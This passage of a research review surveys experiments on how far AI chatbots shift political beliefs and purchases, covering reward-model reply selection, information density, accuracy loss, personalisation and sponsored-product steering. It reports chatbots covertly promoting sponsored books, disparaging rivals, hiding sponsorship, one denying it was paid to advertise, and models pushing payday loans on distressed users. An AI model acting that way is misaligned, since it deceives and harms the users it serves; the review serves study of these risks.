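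A control group that never used the chatbot can't rule out politeness as a reason for changes in reported beliefs. Someone who has talked with a chatbot for several minutes, and can tell which side it was on, may change their rating a little to be agreeable. *The Hidden Puppet Master* has no measurement after the day of the conversation, and it acknowledges that the changes might be "transient compliance". A follow-up weeks later partly solves this, since people have less reason to please a chatbot they no longer remember well.

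### Ratings of persuasiveness

A cheaper method is to show people a text and ask how persuasive it is. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such judgments when it classified its o1 model as a medium risk for political persuasion. They cite earlier research in which a message's perceived persuasiveness rarely correlated with its actual effect. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* says that perceived and actual persuasiveness often go together, but that making people think better of a message does not necessarily change their attitudes.

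People's ratings of how persuasive a text is can overstate or understate how much a model has influenced their beliefs. A woman who already supports a higher minimum wage may rate a well-written case for it as very persuasive, although it barely changes her view. A man who opposes the increase may call the same text propaganda but still be swayed a little by a statistic he remembers from it. Because the errors go in both directions, applying a fixed discount to the ratings will not correct them.

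### The largest study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the biggest study of actual belief change. The team includes the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The study consists of three experiments on British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. It counts 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, and the number of individuals was 42,357. In each conversation, a participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which had been instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants could stop after two turns and still get their basic fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

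Across all conditions, a conversation moved people by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points if they initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. These are large effects by the standards of political persuasion. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, though, because participants had probably given little thought to many of the 707 issues.

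The experiments also varied how the chatbot worked. The table gives the effect before each change, the points it added and the relative gain.

| Change | Effect without it | Points added | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 | 52% |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 | 41% |
| Selecting persuasive replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
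| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Ten times the computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Selecting persuasive replies, leading companies' models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Data about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

In the study's best-known results, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. The 27% gain came from telling the model to use facts. The 51% probably refers to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, whose effect rose from about 6 points to 9 in the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues. The same technique made models from the leading companies only about 6% more persuasive, so the 51% figure is a poor guide to its effect on strong models. The result does show that a model small enough to run on a laptop could be as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company's restrictions on its own chatbot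 therefore offer little protection against someone who can post-train an open model this way.

Model size mattered less than many people expected. Among open models that the team had trained in the same way, ten times more computing power added 1.8 points. Among the companies' own models, the team found no reliable relationship between computing power and persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), both of which Hackenburg and colleagues believe are considerably larger. It also moved people more than the August 2024 version, which is thought to be the same size. OpenAI has not published what it changed between the two, so outsiders can only guess which part of the training made the newer version more persuasive.

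### How a system selects persuasive replies

To select persuasive replies, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how much each person's beliefs had changed. The model predicts how persuasive a possible next reply will be, given the conversation so far. At each turn the chatbot generates 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and sends only the one predicted to be most persuasive.

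Meta's AdLlama also depended on a reward model, but Meta used the scores to train the model that wrote the ads. This method leaves the writing model unchanged, so it works on a closed model that outsiders can't retrain. However, it requires generating a dozen replies for every one the user sees.

A little statistics shows when this will help. Suppose the persuasiveness of the candidates follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of 12 will on average be 1.63σ better than a typical one, and the best of 20 will be 1.87σ better. A real reward model sometimes picks the wrong reply. If its scores have a correlation of ρ with the truth, the expected gain from 12 candidates is about

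1.63 × ρ × σ

Going from 12 candidates to 20 adds only 15%. If the replies are nearly identical, σ is close to zero and choosing among them adds almost nothing, even with a perfect judge. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the leading companies' models gained so little because their answers may be more consistent.

The researchers also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added 0.26 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. One possible reason is that some participants were easy to persuade, so their conversations produced large changes without containing anything special to imitate.

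Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got nearly the opposite result. They trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B in three stages. They started with conspiracy websites, because the model otherwise still refused to write persuasively, and then had it imitate persuasive arguments. Last, they gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour, by a set margin, the one that had changed minds more. The 835 American participants read the resulting texts on ten issues rather than talking to a chatbot. The imitation stage raised attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage, and the training on pairs added only 0.03.

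The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. Dalmiere and colleagues measured the gain from imitation against a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, which may have been unusually unpersuasive. They also had fewer than 170 people per group, and in their experiment GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with most other work. The larger study is the better guide for conversations, but it doesn't show that imitation never works.

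### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues gave each chatbot one of eight instructions. One was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or practise deep canvassing, which means drawing out someone's views at length before arguing. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction to persuade, at least when an AI used them.

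The team then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Professional fact-checkers got similar numbers on a sample. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and for 75% among the companies' models.

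This makes information the leading explanation, though an incomplete one. Selecting persuasive replies added about 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, that predicts a gain of 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.3. So the reward model must also have selected for something else, perhaps better-chosen facts or a better tone. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the claims themselves, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and a chatbot told to use evidence may also sound more confident or write more.

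A cleaner test is to forbid the AI from using facts, as Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) did in two of the election experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

### Elections in three countries

Lin and colleagues ran their experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (certain support for one leading candidate) to 100 (certain support for the other), then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Among the 2,306 US participants, those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

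These gaps are between people whom chatbots tried to persuade in opposite directions. If the chatbots were equally persuasive in both directions, one conversation moved the average voter by half the gap, or about 1.4 points in the United States and about 5 in Canada and Poland. The American figure is presumably lower because nearly everyone there already had a firm opinion of Donald Trump. If opposing campaigns both used such chatbots, their effects would largely cancel out.

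The same team ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, this time with a control group for people with strong views. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot arguing for the proposal ended up 14.8 points more supportive than opponents in the control group. Strong supporters who talked to a chatbot arguing against it moved by only 5.6 points. The larger figure is very uncertain because the sample included just 99 opponents, but it fits the idea that people are easier to persuade on less familiar questions.

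When Lin and colleagues told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. This is the best evidence that factual claims cause much of the persuasion, because the drop would be hard to explain if people were responding only to the chatbot's politeness and attention.

One referee, in the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), objected that a committed voter's move from 100 to 98 doesn't matter. That is a fair objection to the scale, but voting intentions also changed. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked to its rival, and the equivalent figure for Mark Carney in Canada was 8.4. These results are not evidence about actual votes. Participants also knew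 that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and had agreed to listen to it.

### Accuracy

Information could persuade without being true. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. The average was 77, and 81% scored above 50, which the team counted as accurate.

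Accuracy fell in most of the conditions that made the chatbots more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. Selecting persuasive replies lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. Imitation training, which did not increase persuasion, raised accuracy by almost 5 points.

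The team also estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be if someone combined everything that worked. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose settings it predicted would be most persuasive. In those conversations, people moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 if they had started out opposed. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which roughly seven (30%) were false or misleading, while the average chatbot made 5.6 claims, of which roughly one (16%) was false or misleading.

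The falsehoods may not be why people were persuaded. A model that has to produce 25 facts on bus subsidies may run out of true ones. Among conditions with the same number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. They also told one large Llama model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A regulator would most like to know whether a chatbot restricted to true claims would be just as persuasive, and none of these experiments measured that.

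Lin and colleagues instructed their chatbots to stick to the facts, and most of their claims were accurate. But in all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others. The accuracy scores call for some caution. In one example in the supplement, the AI checker gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, mainly for being subjective and biased. A checker that treats opinions as factual errors will make persuasive writing look less accurate than it is.

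### Does personal data help?

Much of the alarm about AI persuasion concerns personalisation, the idea that a system that knows someone's age, politics and worries can find the argument that will persuade them. Researchers disagree sharply about how much more persuasive personalisation makes these systems.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in three ways. They gave the chatbot the person's initial rating and reasons, trained models on conversations that came with such data, and gave the data to the reward model that picked the replies. In the last two cases, the data also included age, gender, education, party and several other facts. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a 95% range from 0.22 to 0.64, and no version added more than 1 point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that removing personalisation lowered the effect by 1.6 points, but the true change could have been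 anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

On the other side, Dalmiere and colleagues describe a 900-person experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, with access to personal information, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human opponent did. The figure sounds large because it refers to odds; starting from an even chance, it means a rise in probability from 50% to 64.4%. More importantly, the human opponent had no personal information, so the figure doesn't separate the benefit of personalisation from GPT-4's other advantages.

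*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) compared AI-written messages with each other, which is a fairer test. People rated political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. For each standard deviation more liberal they were, they were also willing to donate about $2 more out of $100 to a politician who used the matching messages. But the ratings have the same weakness as all persuasiveness ratings, and a liberal may give more to a politician who sounds liberal without having changed her mind. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) warns of a "manipulation machine" that infers people's personalities from what they read and writes ads to match. These are single ads, which can't respond to the reader.

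That difference may resolve much of the dispute. An advertiser has to guess what the reader cares about, so personal data can help a lot. In a conversation, people say what bothers them, and even a chatbot with no prior data about them can respond to it. The "non-personalised" chatbots in the British experiments were personalised in this sense from the second turn onwards, so a profile had less to add.

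For political conversations with strangers, the best estimate of the extra benefit from personalization is about half a point. It might be larger for a company that holds years of someone's chats and purchases, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models only answers to a short questionnaire, which contain much less information.

### How long the change lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

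For the American election, Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. They compared how far each person's view had moved just after the conversation with how far it was from its starting point at the follow-up. For each point of immediate change, 0.34 points remained. If everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their old view, the figure would be 0.25.

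This method can't separate movement caused by the chatbot from movement that would have happened anyway. A direct comparison between the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. It gave a similar estimate, 26% of the original gap, but one too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Lin and colleagues show in simulations that the direct comparison often misses small real effects. That is a good defence of their method, but the American result is still only suggestive.

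The first experiment by Chen and colleagues is stronger on this point. They randomly assigned 5,198 people to a chatbot, a video of a person arguing for the same policy, or an unrelated video. The chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbot raised support for immigrants on a five-point scale by 0.363 points immediately and by 0.206 points after five weeks. On a scale from 0 to 100, these effects are about 9 and 5 points, so more than half of the effect remained. About a third of the participants did not return, but those who did were still in their randomly assigned groups, including the neutral comparison group.

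A single follow-up cannot show whether the remaining effect keeps fading or levels off. These participants also did not hear the argument again, whereas a chatbot they used every day might repeat it.

### Comparison with human persuaders

The human video in that experiment showed a teacher talking for three minutes about good students who could not afford college. Chen and colleagues chose it because it had worked well before. It moved people by 0.349 points immediately and 0.196 after five weeks, practically the same as the chatbot. Whether the chatbot said it was an AI or claimed to be human made no detectable difference, which weakens the case for relying on labels to protect people.

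In their second experiment, with 5,267 people, Chen and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and compared it with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the ads raised the share of supporters by the same amount, and the ads had a slightly larger effect on the five-point scale. Ads are short and play to people who never asked for them, whereas voters have to choose to talk to a chatbot, so the researchers treat the cost of reaching people as a separate question.

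Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested four models in August 2025. On immigration, the chatbots raised the share of supporters by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised it by 13.6 points. The minimum wage ad failed to play because of a technical fault, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by taking the result from the 2025 study and adjusting it for differences between the samples. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model on both issues. Grok 4, the least persuasive on immigration, still beat the immigration ad by 5 points.

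Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the improvement to the models' greater general ability, which is plausible, but the chatbots' instructions and the amount they wrote had also changed. The older chatbots had instructions based on training materials for canvassers, with much advice on listening and building rapport. In the British experiments, an instruction of that type did worse than simply asking the model to persuade. The newer chatbots also wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 in the second of the 2025 experiments. If much of the persuasive effect comes from the information a chatbot provides, writing twice as many words would make any model more persuasive.

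A video or an ad can't answer an objection, so none of this shows that a chatbot is more persuasive than a skilled person in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues think it might be, because no human can produce relevant facts as quickly, but they did not test this.

Newer models have since replaced all those used in these experiments. The newest models in the British experiments were GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and the studies that followed up after a month or more used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the chatbots of the 2024 election. In November 2025 Chen, Kalla and Le ran a second experiment with GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, but they measured attitudes only immediately after the conversation. Current models may well persuade more than these figures suggest, and how long their effects last is unknown.

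The effect of the British study's most reliable technique, telling the model to supply facts and evidence, depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instruction and found that, on average, it was no more persuasive than a plain request to persuade. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash a little, but with GPT-4.1 it cut the effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. A campaign using that instruction with GPT-4.1 would therefore have lost about a quarter of its persuasive effect.

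## Measuring how far a chatbot changes what people buy

Purchases are easier to observe than opinions because researchers can watch what people take instead of asking what they think. This reduces the risk of polite answers, but researchers can't tell from the choice alone whether the chatbot changed what someone wanted. A reader who takes the book a chatbot recommends may have come to want it, or she may have found five books equally appealing and let the chatbot choose.

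In an early study, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people talk to a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two products and then say which they would buy. The share choosing a product was about 36 percentage points higher when the assistant favoured it than when it favoured the other. As in the election experiments, this gap compares steering in opposite directions, so steering in one direction changed the share by about 18 points if both worked equally well. About 39% of participants did not notice the steering. However, the purchase was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by choosing carelessly.

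### The book experiment

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, offered people a product they expected to keep. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who read e-books at least once a week, and let each choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles costing $2.99 to $10. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid out the price in cash, but they learned this only after collecting all the data.)

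Software randomly selected one in five of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored. "Sponsored" here means that the system promoted the book; no publisher had paid for this. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2). The chatbot looked up five books at a time and showed them in a row that people could swipe through.

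| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Diverted from another book |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 3% |
| Chatbot that showed the sponsored book first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 52% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 44% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 26% |

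The figures in the middle column need to be compared with 20%, the share expected if the promotion had no influence. Because the software chose the sponsored books at random, readers who ignored the promotion would still choose one about one time in five, whatever their tastes and however much better some of the books were. Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence requires this comparison. On this measure, instructions to persuade added about 41 percentage points.

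The last column of the table follows from the same baseline. Without promotion, 80% of people would have chosen an unsponsored book. If a fraction d of them switched, then

share choosing a sponsored book = 20% + 80% × d

For the persuading chatbot, d is 41.2 / 80, or about 52%. This assumes that the promotion put nobody off a sponsored book. If it did put some people off, the chatbot must have diverted more of the others to reach the same total.

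Top position alone had little effect. The search page's 22.4% is statistically indistinguishable from the 20% baseline. The neutral chatbot's 26.8% is above the baseline, but Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish it statistically from the search page's figure. One likely reason is that position affects what people see first, and people can look over a row of five books in a few seconds. In a shop with thousands of results, many customers never look past the first few, so top position probably has a larger effect there.

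The neutral and persuading chatbots had identical screens and both put the sponsored book first, so the 34-point difference between them must come from what the chatbots wrote.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models and suggest that current leading models share this ability. That is plausible, but with about 80 people per model in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real gap of 10 points between two models.

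### How the chatbots persuaded

To find out how the chatbots had acted on their instructions, Salvi and colleagues defined eleven persuasive techniques and had three language models label every book description for them. They counted a technique only when all three models agreed. The labels matched those of human annotators well.

The chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for almost every sponsored book and hardly ever for the others. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes far more often and used about 67 more words to describe them. Outright false claims were rare, though about 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. The chatbots also disparaged the unsponsored books, attaching caveats to them 55 percentage points more often and frequently giving them a flat line that read like a genre label.

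How the chatbot treated the alternatives seems to have mattered most. Conversations in which it hedged about every rival but never about the sponsored book were 21 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than conversations that treated all books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 12 for personalisation. These are correlations, because the models chose their own techniques and may have used some of them in response to readers who were already keen on the sponsored book. They still matter for regulation, because a rule against false or exaggerated claims about the advertised product would not stop a chatbot from being unenthusiastic about everything else.

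In the political experiments, persuasion seemed to come mainly from facts. Here the chatbots used less analytical language for sponsored books, although the extra 67 words presumably included some information.

### Who noticed, and what the labels did

After choosing, participants said whether they had seen any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuading chatbot reported bias, and 80% of the books they named were indeed sponsored. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intentions, 14.6% reported bias.

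The covert chatbots toned down their techniques, especially the flat descriptions of rival books, and the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by about 20 percentage points. An advertiser who wants to stay undetected therefore has to give up some sales, at least with these models and instructions. Even so, the covert chatbots raised the share above the baseline by three times as much as putting the sponsored book first did.

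In the labelled condition, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and the sponsored books carried visible labels. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower than without labels, which is not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, since the published standard errors imply a range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled condition in February and the unlabelled one in January, so assignment to the two conditions was not fully random. The safest reading is that a label of this kind leaves most of the chatbot's effect in place.

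The researchers also scored how well people identified the promotion, giving zero to anyone who reported no bias. The labelled group averaged only 35%. Some of them may have noticed that a book was sponsored but scored zero because they thought the chatbot's advice was fair anyway, so the low average doesn't show that most people overlooked the label.

### A new want or a different pick

Each participant could then keep the chosen book or swap it for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the condition, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of "genuine conviction", because people who had merely given in to a sales pitch should have readily taken the money.

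A less dramatic explanation is that participants had little reason to prefer one book over another. Around two thirds gave up a book for a dollar, although the average catalogue price was $7.40, and in a pilot almost everyone took the cash when offered two dollars. Most evidently did not much want the book they had picked, whether or not the chatbot had persuaded them. The chatbot's search tool also returned the five books that best matched the reader's request, so the sponsored one was always a reasonable fit. If five thrillers suit a reader about equally well, a chatbot can steer her to any of them, and she will value it as much as the one she would have found herself.

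If the chatbots had made people want the books more, the persuaded groups should have turned down the dollar more often. Salvi and colleagues predicted that conversation would raise the share who kept their book, but it didn't. This is weak evidence that the chatbots changed which book people picked rather than how much they wanted one. It is weak because the figures combine people who took the sponsored book with people who resisted.

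The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. In the three persuasion conditions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It also fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, which had hardly influenced anyone, and by 1.2 points with the search page, too little to distinguish from zero. So part of the fall in the persuasion conditions probably reflects irritation at the hidden purpose of the chat rather than regret about the book.

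The distinction would matter little to a publisher. If people kept sponsored books as often as other books, about 35% of the time, then 21 of every 100 customers would leave with a sponsored book after active persuasion, compared with 8 after an ordinary search. But the distinction matters a great deal for estimating what AI could do to a whole population. Moving readers from one thriller to another redistributes money among publishers, whereas De Beers persuaded Japanese couples to want diamond rings, which had played no part in their courtship.

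To tell whether the chatbot changed people's tastes or only swayed a choice between books they liked about equally, researchers would need a longer study with real prices. Before any conversation, participants would rank different kinds of book and state the most they would pay for each. The chatbot would then promote a kind the person had ranked low, instead of one of five they liked about equally. Afterwards the researchers could cut the price of a rival book by 50 cents, then a dollar, and so on, until the participant switched to it. A month later, participants would shop again with their own money and no chatbot. If the chatbot had only swayed a close choice, a small discount would reverse it and the effect would be gone after a month. Someone who had acquired a taste for historical novels would pay extra for one and buy another without prompting.

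Such a study would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who would buy anyway and d is the difference to detect. If 20% of the control group buys historical novels and the chatbot's lasting effect is 3 points, n is about 2,800, before allowing for people who drop out. The book experiment had about 400 per group, which was enough to detect differences of around 10 points.

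### Ads inside ordinary answers

People mostly use chatbots for things other than shopping. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred the user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a relevant product and worked it into the reply. The 179 participants used the chatbot for about half an hour to write stories, cover letters or meal plans, and did not know that the study was about advertising. One group saw no ads, one saw unlabelled ads, and one saw ads with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5.

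Between two thirds and seven eighths of the people who got ads noticed products or brands in the replies, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. Some thought the advertisers' links were sources, which made the chatbot seem more credible. About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and no more than four people clicked it. More people than that asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

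With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more helpful and credible than the one with no ads, and they rated it lower when the ads had labels. Each group had only about 30 people, so small differences in these ratings may be noise. The study didn't measure whether anyone bought anything, so it is much better evidence about whether people notice ads than about how ads affect sales.

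A teacher in the study asked the chatbot for help with a cover letter. The draft described how she made classroom materials on "platforms like Canva", a design service that the chatbot was promoting. If she had sent it, she would have been advertising Canva to a prospective employer under her own name, and the employer would not have seen any advertising label shown in the chat window.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, found a similar tension between what users like and what they notice. They collected more than 18,000 judgments from people comparing pairs of replies that differed only in where the ad appeared. The more noticeable an ad was in a given position, the less people tended to like the reply. Labels shifted their preference towards ads at the end. A company that tuned its chatbot to maximise user satisfaction could therefore drift unintentionally towards ads that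 people overlook.

### When the operator only drops a hint

The persuading chatbots in the book experiment were clearly told to promote products. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models behave when the operator only encourages them to favour a sponsor. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a flight website. The system prompt suggested prioritising certain airlines, and the user asked for help choosing between two flights. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much.

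Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the researchers recorded whether the model mentioned the sponsored one anyway. When it did, they checked whether it praised that flight more than the user's choice and whether it failed to say the flight was sponsored. The ranges cover results for richer and poorer users and for different amounts of reasoning before the answer.

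| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Praised the sponsored flight more | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

The model that pushed the sponsored flight hardest was also the most open about the sponsorship, while Claude 4.5 Opus hardly pushed the flight but almost never disclosed that it was sponsored. A single score for how well a model treats customers would hide this difference. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, so fact-checking would not have revealed the pushing or the missing disclosures.

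The models also recommended the more expensive flight more often to users who seemed well-off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poorer (49%). When the researchers stated the airline's commission and the user's funds, most models responded more consistently to the funds than to the commission. Apparently they were following the company's hint more than calculating its profit, unless the customer gave them a reason not to follow it. Even when a user could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the more expensive one about a fifth of the time.

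The most troubling test involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote certain lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1% of conversations, while every other model in this test recommended the loans at least 60% of the time. The prompt's condition gave the models an easy reason to refuse, and Claude's results suggest that a current model can do so.

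When Wu and colleagues explicitly told the models to consider only the customer's interests, most recommended the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often in over 90% of cases.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models in *Just Ask for a Table*. The rate for the more expensive flight ranged from 17% to 81%, which supports the original finding that models vary widely. They also found that a short request from the user removes most of the bias, a defence discussed later. Nearly all the models promoted payday lenders by the team's count, which included any mention of a lender, even a warning against it. They estimate from 30 replies that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few for such a precise estimate.

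In a failed early attempt, the researchers measured a rate of just 4.7% for the more expensive flight because the AI judge marking the answers ran out of space before giving its verdict, and the software recorded "unclear". Anyone comparing such rates across studies should first check how each team marked the answers.

These experiments measure what models recommend. Wu and colleagues did not test whether people would follow the advice. Even combined with the book results, the experiments don't show that a flight website could sell half its customers a ticket at twice the price, because the readers paid nothing for their books and so had no reason to resist a recommendation because of price.

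### AI-written and human-written ads

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human ads for an imaginary phone in the format most advertising still uses, a picture and a few words. In its first study, 400 people chose between one-line messages aimed at particular personality types. They chose GPT-3.5's messages 51.1% of the time and the human-written ones 48.9%, which is effectively a tie.

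In the second study, 800 people each saw a pair of complete ads, one by humans and one combining text from a newer language model with an AI-generated image. This time 59.1% preferred the AI ad. The preference was strongest for ads that appealed to expert authority (63.0%) or to the phone's popularity (62.5%), and almost disappeared for ads that warned of limited supply.

This result is less reliable than the number of participants suggests, because the study used only four pairs of ads and each person saw one pair. It shows that people liked four particular AI ads about as well as or better than four human ones. One of the researchers had picked each AI ad from the output of three models. A different set of human ads might have reversed the result.

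Participants who correctly identified the AI ad were 21 points less likely to have preferred it. Meguellati and colleagues call this a penalty for detection. But participants stated their preference before guessing which ad was the AI ad, so some may have guessed the one they disliked.

None of this is evidence about sales. Meta's test of AdLlama measured real clicks, but it compared one AI writer with another. For advertisers, the practical case for AI copy rests more on cost than on these preferences, since copy that only matches human writers' work is still valuable if it is almost free.

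### From the experiment to the shop

In one of the few studies of ordinary use, *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) tracked volunteers' web browsing alongside their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They looked for cases in which a chatbot recommended a brand to someone who had shown no recent interest in it. In 7.2% of these cases, the person searched for the brand on Google within a week, compared with 2.9% in similar periods before the conversation. Visits to a shop's page for the brand rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Interest in competing brands that the same answers left out rose by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, so a general interest in shopping can't explain most of the increase.

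The recommendations were not random, though, and a chatbot may name the brand that a user was already leaning towards. Iannelli and Ai could not see purchases, and they don't disclose how many people they followed. They both work for Scrunch AI, which produces reports from this data. Their results also concern recommendations in general, so they don't show how much more a chatbot would influence people if it were instructed to sell.

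Even taken at face value, these effects are a few percentage points, compared with 41 in the book experiment. The difference is probably mainly because everyone in that experiment had to choose a book, while in ordinary life most people who hear about a brand do nothing. The experiment estimates how strongly a chatbot can direct a choice that someone is about to make, so the figure shouldn't be applied to people who are not shopping.

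Participants in the book experiment also received $2 for a task of about eleven minutes, which gave them little reason to compare books carefully. A buyer spending $1,000 on a laptop has more to lose and may check the advice. But laptops are also harder to judge than novels, so the buyer may depend more on an adviser. A single session also cannot show how trust develops. Whether customers like the first recommended book may affect whether they follow or ignore later suggestions.

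The readers also heard from only one seller. If a chatbot promoted all five books in the row equally, each would again have a 20% chance of being chosen on average, and the 41-point advantage would disappear. Rivals could also compete outside the chatbot, with lower prices, reviews or their own assistants. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up online, which made them less likely to see a bad review of the promoted book.

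## Estimating the shift across a whole population

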